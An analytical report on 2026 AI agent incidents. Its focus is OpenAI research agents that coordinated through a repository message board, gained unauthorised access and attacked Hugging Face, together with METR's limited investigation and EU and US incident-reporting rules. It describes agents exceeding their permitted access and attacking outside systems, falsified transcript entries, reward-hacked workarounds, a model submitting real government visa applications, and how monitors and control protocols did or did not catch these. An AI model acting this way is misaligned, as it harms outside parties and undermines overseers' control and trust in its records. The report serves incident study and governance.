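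OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings in unauthorised ways increasingly often during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. That pattern is consistent with rewards having taught the behaviour, but OpenAI would have to train otherwise similar models with and without those rewards to confirm this. When Anthropic revised the diagnosis of its own incidents, it also traced them to how training handled impossible tasks, which makes the explanation more plausible.

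OpenAI attributes the incident to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Its own findings suggest these conditions were closely connected. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and teamwork. Impossible tasks gave persistent agents a reason to look for help, and teamwork training probably made a message board seem a natural place to find it. If one condition makes the others more likely, anyone who treats them as independent will underestimate the chance of a repeat.

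### Warnings and the decision to continue

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble several times before the company connected its agents to Hugging Face.

| Date | What staff saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Work continued; the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the board was |
| 27 June | An alert about network scanning, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the repository as a message board | On-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run |
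| 5 July | The crashed repository, and signs that agents had administrator access | Engineers repaired it and tests resumed two days later |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity involving the repository's credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests and traced the attack |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". At Texas City, staff had also reported faulty instruments before the restart. In both cases, people inside the organisation had important information that had not reached those who decided whether to continue.

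Stopping the June run would not have been enough by itself to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, although the June decision is an obvious candidate for the root cause. The agents that attacked came from runs that started on or after 7 July, after OpenAI had already stopped its tests once, made repairs and started again. Stopping in June would have helped only if it had led somebody to ask why agents were talking to one another, and whether the model had learned to do so in training.

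Neither report explains why the on-call staff thought the run could continue. They may have had good reasons, since network scanning is normal in a hacking test and a team that sees many harmless alerts learns to expect the next one to be harmless too. They may not have known that the agents were supposed to be unable to communicate, or they may have known but been reluctant to interrupt an expensive test. Each possibility would require a different fix, and an investigator following Dekker's advice would need to interview the staff to find out which was right.

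The reports leave similar questions open about the team that noticed the board in May and the managers who approved the restart in July. METR's terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing the "process and operating practices" behind its response, so its August report describes what people did but does not analyse why.

OpenAI nevertheless announced new rules for such decisions. When monitors detect concerning behaviour, the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false, and should pause the work if they cannot. OpenAI also plans to list unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate. These rules would have helped on 27 June. It is less clear whether they would help with an unlisted warning sign, because OpenAI has not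 explained how its staff came to regard this one as acceptable.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's plan covers security, monitoring, alignment and incident response, so it goes well beyond adding the missing controls. The table below sorts its main actions by the type of finding they address.

| Type of finding | What went wrong | Main planned changes |
|---|---|---|
| Control gaps | One service offered a way around the isolation, many jobs shared a login, and monitors did not cover most research runs | Separate layers of isolation, and monitoring of reasoning text wherever a model uses tools |
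| Agents' judgment | Agents joined an attack that they knew was out of scope, and accepted goals from other agents | Training against harm to outsiders and against trusting messages from unverified sources |
| Systemic conditions | Agents faced impossible tasks, and training rewarded some workarounds | Fewer rewards for exploiting flaws, and set points for intervening in a training run |
| People's decisions | Staff saw warnings and let the work continue | Rules on when to escalate, whom to involve and who can stop the work |

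OpenAI has also said it is training models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken. This addresses the systemic conditions more directly than another layer of isolation would. At the time of the report, the company was still pausing some work on models and had delayed the release of its next model, Astra, according to Axios. The August reports came too early to show whether the training changes work.

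### Would the usual safeguards have prevented it?

The strongest evidence in favour of controls is an experiment OpenAI ran after the incident. It tested how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks systems outside its task, comparing the short, general instructions it normally gives research models with the setup its customers use. The customer setup has different software around the model and a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that encourages the model to stay within bounds. With that setup, the rate of attacks could fall by more than 99 per cent.

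OpenAI could have made these changes before July, and their effect was enormous. They would not necessarily have spoiled the test, because an agent told to leave other systems alone can still attack the software it has been assigned. The finding is also evidence against the low rank that the hospital action hierarchy would give a written instruction. AISI's experiments with Mythos 5 similarly showed that a clear prohibition can work far better than extra facts.

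These findings warrant caution. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says that the rate "can" fall this far, which may describe the best case. It does not give the original rate, the number of runs or the model it tested. The report names the coding product Codex as the source of the customer setup in one place and ChatGPT in another. OpenAI also changed the prompt and the software together, so the comparison does not show how much either contributed. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it had given the agents in July.

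A lower attack rate among individual agents might also give less protection when agents act as a group. Suppose OpenAI runs 20,000 agents and 5 per cent of them would attack an outside system. A hundredfold reduction cuts the number of attackers from 1,000 to 10. In July, one agent found the login details for Hugging Face and posted them for the rest, so ten could be enough if the others were willing to follow. The same prompt might also make the others refuse, and then the protection would be better than the individual figures suggest. To find out, OpenAI would have to test whole groups that share a message board, with and without the customer setup.

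This result is also debatable as evidence for controls alone. Unlike a network block, a system prompt works by changing what the agent decides. If a few sentences can reduce the attacks so much, the agents' judgment was an important cause and OpenAI had an easy way to influence it. An investigator could accurately file the result under either "missing safeguard" or "agent's choice".

OpenAI's evidence on monitoring has a different weakness, which is that the company had used hindsight to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour. It ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, on some of the July runs, and the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI also says its current monitors of reasoning text would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But the report gives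 no rate of false alarms. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it, and staff had received one on 27 June.

### How independent was the outside investigation?

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. The two sides agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. That period excluded the first message board in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, which finally triggered the alert.

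The investigators could disclose the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. Their private report contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI let them publish 30 of these word for word. METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was removed. METR could not question the main research model, which OpenAI had also made unavailable to its own researchers, so it could not run replay experiments on that model like those Anthropic ran on its own.

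The repeat visits gave the investigators a much stronger basis for their conclusions. After the second visit, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen because they contained signs of the intrusion. OpenAI's check suggested that these held only about 30 per cent of the relevant activity. METR asked for more, and the final set of around 1,300 transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the main board.

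METR identifies two further problems with its evidence. First, the transcripts were so long that it had to delegate most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. METR found no deliberate deception but was not confident that it would have noticed any. Second, about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though the ones METR found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI reported that no tampering it had observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Both statements could be true if METR was reading a different set of records, but neither report establishes whether it was.

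Critics mostly objected to the investigation's terms. A reader commenting on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong accused OpenAI of demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted outside investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American air crash, and suggested requiring this for serious incidents if companies would not agree to it.

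METR had called for broader investigations in July. Its proposal included three topics that its agreement with OpenAI left out: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI's report partly covers the last topic, but METR had no mandate to check that part.

METR still thinks the arrangement set an "excellent precedent". It praised OpenAI for bringing in outsiders during its own investigation, sharing unredacted transcripts and providing more data on request. METR also admitted that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators again. These concerns affected its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions.

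That admission makes METR more credible about its own limits, but it also supports the critics' case. The arrangement worked well for studying the agents, because OpenAI was willing to supply the records and METR could check how complete they were. It worked badly for studying OpenAI itself, because the investigators' terms did not let them ask the on-call staff why they had let the run continue on 27 June. They spoke to nine of the company's researchers, but asked them about the agents and the data.

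## Do reporting rules and incentives push post-mortems towards checklists?

METR could study OpenAI's agents only because OpenAI invited it, and OpenAI set the terms. A legal duty to investigate would not depend on an invitation. The EU and two US states now have rules on when AI companies must report an incident and what the report must contain. None of these rules prescribes a list of controls or any other method, and the state laws don't require companies to explain an incident at all.

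### What companies have to report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to report serious incidents. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal. *Article 73* of the Act separately covers providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

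The American laws are the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to "frontier" models, which they define by the amount of computing used to train them.

| | EU Code | Article 73 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model contributed to a serious cybersecurity breach, or to serious harm to people, rights, property, the environment or critical infrastructure | A high-risk system contributed to a serious incident, such as a death or disrupted infrastructure | Death or injury from loss of control or unauthorised access to a model's weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by a model | Same as SB 53 |
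| First report | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | 2 days for infrastructure or widespread infringements, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Content | Nine items, including the chain of events and a root cause analysis | Not itemised, but the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | Same as SB 53 |
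| Later reports | Updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution | A complete report if the first was incomplete | Optional | Optional |
| Method named | None | None | None | None |
| Question about the model's behaviour | Yes: its outputs and what contributed to them | None | Only in deciding whether deception makes an incident reportable | Same as SB 53 |

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment in July postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) does not mention whether incident reporting was also postponed, so providers would be unwise to assume it was.

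The Code comes closest to requiring an account of the agent's judgment. A company must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. Commenting on an earlier draft, Ezell and colleagues complained that the EU had not explained how to conduct a root cause analysis or what information to base it on. The final wording gives some guidance on what information to use but none on the method. After an incident like the PocketOS deletion, a developer could list the delete command, the mismatched credentials and the guardrail that let the command through, and reasonably claim to have complied. The wording does not clearly require the developer to add replay experiments or training records.

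Under the American laws, the model's behaviour matters mainly for deciding whether a company has to report. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can count as an incident even if nobody is hurt. But the deception has to happen outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increase the risk of a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The company then fills in four items, which do not include the cause of the incident.

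Several of the 2026 incidents probably fell outside California's definition. State officials said that the attack on Hugging Face did, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, although OpenAI did notify the EU. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes another case, which Anthropic disclosed in October. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. Nobody was hurt, so Anthropic would almost certainly have had no duty to tell California.

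### Do short deadlines produce shallow findings?

A company with five days to report a breach will tend to know more about its controls than about its agent's reasoning, because an engineer can often find a missing permission in an afternoon, while Anthropic and AISI needed weeks for their replay experiments. Anthropic said that speed had limited its first analysis.

The European rules let companies report an incident before they have finished analysing it. Under the Code, they can leave the root cause analysis out of the first report, and Article 73 allows an incomplete first report. Anthropic published its full assessment 48 days after it began searching its records. AISI took 87 days from the first alert, but about three weeks from the date by which it had finished its main repairs. Both would have met the Code's limit of 60 days after an incident is resolved.

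The order of events is a bigger problem than the number of days. Under the Code, an incident counts as resolved once the company has adopted corrective measures, so the company can choose its repairs before it has to explain the incident to anyone. OpenAI did much the same when it repaired its package repository in July. The four-weekly updates reduce this risk only slightly, because a company only has to add further information "as available".

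New York never requested an analysis, so its 72-hour deadline can't crowd one out, even though it looks harsher. Companies in both states may amend their reports but don't have to, so the danger is that the first report will also be the last. More time alone would not be enough. Hospital teams often have a month or more, and Hong Kong's panels still produced mostly weak recommendations.

### What an auditor can close

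Auditors need items they can mark as finished, which favours adding an undo window over an open-ended investigation into why an agent takes drastic steps. The *Reporting Template* (2025), a draft form for Article 73, has a space for possible root causes. It also has yes-or-no questions on whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment and whether the assessment is still adequate, both of which the provider could answer after a short meeting.

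American laws may add to the pressure towards checklists. A large developer that breaks its own published safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million in California. In New York, the limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Developers therefore have a reason to promise things they can easily prove they have done.

There is little evidence that audits change what investigators find. The only Texas City recommendation still open is the one on mergers and budget cuts, which suggests that such recommendations are hard to close, but the Chemical Safety Board still included it in its report.

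Auditors can also check an agent's behaviour if it is stated as a test result. Anthropic has already measured how often its models try to cross a test environment's boundary, and an auditor could require that rate to be below an agreed limit on tasks the developer has not seen. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* similarly proposes that insurers use performance test scores, alongside a customer's safeguards, to set prices. The pressure towards controls comes partly from auditors' habits, and better tests could weaken it.

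### Does liability discourage deeper answers?

A developer that writes "our training made the model reckless" in a post-mortem may give evidence to everyone the model has harmed, so it is safer to write "the customer's token was too powerful". Amazon's description of its December outage as "user error" shows how a company can choose an accurate cause that protects its product.

Admitting a control gap is not always safer for a company, though, because a court may find it easier to call a missing undo window negligent than to judge a decision about training data. Liability gives each company a reason to attribute an incident to somebody else's controls or choices. The RAISE Act expressly leaves a large developer free to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible.

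Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, and the RAISE Act gives private citizens no new right to sue over violations. But neither state guarantees that a report will be kept out of a lawsuit brought on other grounds. The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal comments that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

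Recent disclosures by AI developers count against the strongest version of this worry. Anthropic called its own removal of certain training tasks a mistake, and OpenAI disclosed that it had sometimes rewarded workarounds, though neither had to publish this. Still, their incidents caused no known deaths, and both companies had reputations for openness to protect. After a fatal incident, a developer's lawyers would probably be much more cautious. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that wrongful death suits over AI had already begun by 2025, so developers may soon have to decide what to disclose about a death.

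### The case for fixed lists

If every company investigates in its own way, nobody can combine the results. This matters more for AI than for most products, because three developers' models account for over 80 per cent of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. A regulator could trace losses at ten companies to one model's tendency only if all ten had answered the same questions.

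Medicine has a precedent in the Closed Claims Project, which pooled malpractice claims and turned the findings into recommended practices. According to the insurance proposal, the project helped bring about a sharp fall in deaths. Its records came from legal disputes, which suggests that liability can produce useful evidence as well as suppress it. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 also seeks comparability, and aims to match the OECD's reporting framework wherever possible.

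But reports can be comparable without being lists of controls. A form could easily classify the visa applications both by control, as "test agent could reach a live website", and by behaviour, as "agent switched to a real system when its practice system failed". The behavioural category would group them with Anthropic's January incident, in which a model that had lost its target broke into somebody else's machine.

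Behavioural categories would be less reliable, since even experts often disagree about where an agent went wrong, while most engineers can agree on whether a token granted too much access. That is a reason to collect the underlying records along with the category. California will publish yearly anonymised totals from 2027, and New York from 2028. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) contains the same four items as California's law, so neither state can count causes of either kind unless companies volunteer them.

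### A second report, and the records to write it

A compulsory follow-up report is probably the easiest remedy. The most useful findings about the 2026 incidents came from the second round of work, and the Code already requires a final report. New York might not need a new law, because the RAISE Act lets the office in charge consider requiring more information after an incident. A second report could repeat the first, so the form would have to require the company to say what it has learned about the agent's behaviour since the first. GovAI also wants developers to plan their repairs and somebody to check that they carry them out.

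Investigators can't examine an incident later unless its records have been kept. Companies that follow the Code must keep the information they gather on an incident for at least five years, but that doesn't help if they deleted the logs before noticing the incident. Anthropic found its January incident only after July, long after logs kept for 30 days would have been deleted. GovAI recommends specifying which data developers must preserve, though keeping agents' logs for longer increases the privacy risk because they can contain customers' private information.

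The model is also evidence, because investigators need a working copy of it for replay experiments. None of the four reporting rules expressly requires a developer to keep one. Under Article 73, a provider must tell the authorities before altering a system during an investigation in ways that could affect later study of the causes, but it can then make the change.

### Who should investigate?

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, works separately from the aviation regulator and the courts. It looks for causes and recommends changes. Federal law keeps its reports out of damages suits, although lawyers can use its investigators' factual findings. An airline therefore has less to fear from the Board's opinion about why a crash happened, and victims can still sue.

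An investigator's independence doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*, reports that the Board found 11 of 33 responses from the Federal Aviation Administration unacceptable after the 2025 collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport. The two agencies disagreed, for example, about whether to require equipment that receives the positions of nearby aircraft. The Board can publish its objections, but it can't overrule the regulator.

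Proposals for AI are less developed. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November on such a bill in Congress. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, including those during training and testing. It also recommends piloting "safe harbours", which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly. A broad safe harbour could let a careless developer escape responsibility by confessing, so the narrower protection used in aviation seems a better starting point.

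The White House has so far concentrated on reporting. According to Hoefer, its AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm quickly, then put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for responding to incidents. Besides a reporting channel, an investigating body would also need the power to demand transcripts, run the model and question managers about decisions such as OpenAI's in June. METR could not do this under its agreement.

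A national board would be unlikely to investigate a loss as small as PocketOS's, but an insurer might. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, and that they choose technical specialists in advance to help after an incident. It also proposes that insurers pool what they learn in a database.

This would work only for insured companies. Most insurance for agents' mistakes currently comes from policies that don't mention AI, and some insurers have begun to exclude such losses. An insurer also wants to know who else might pay, so its investigators could be drawn towards a supplier's failed control. A customer such as PocketOS can hand over only its own records, not those of the company that trained the model. Before selling a policy, an insurer could require the customer's contracts with its AI suppliers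 to give investigators access to the suppliers' evidence.
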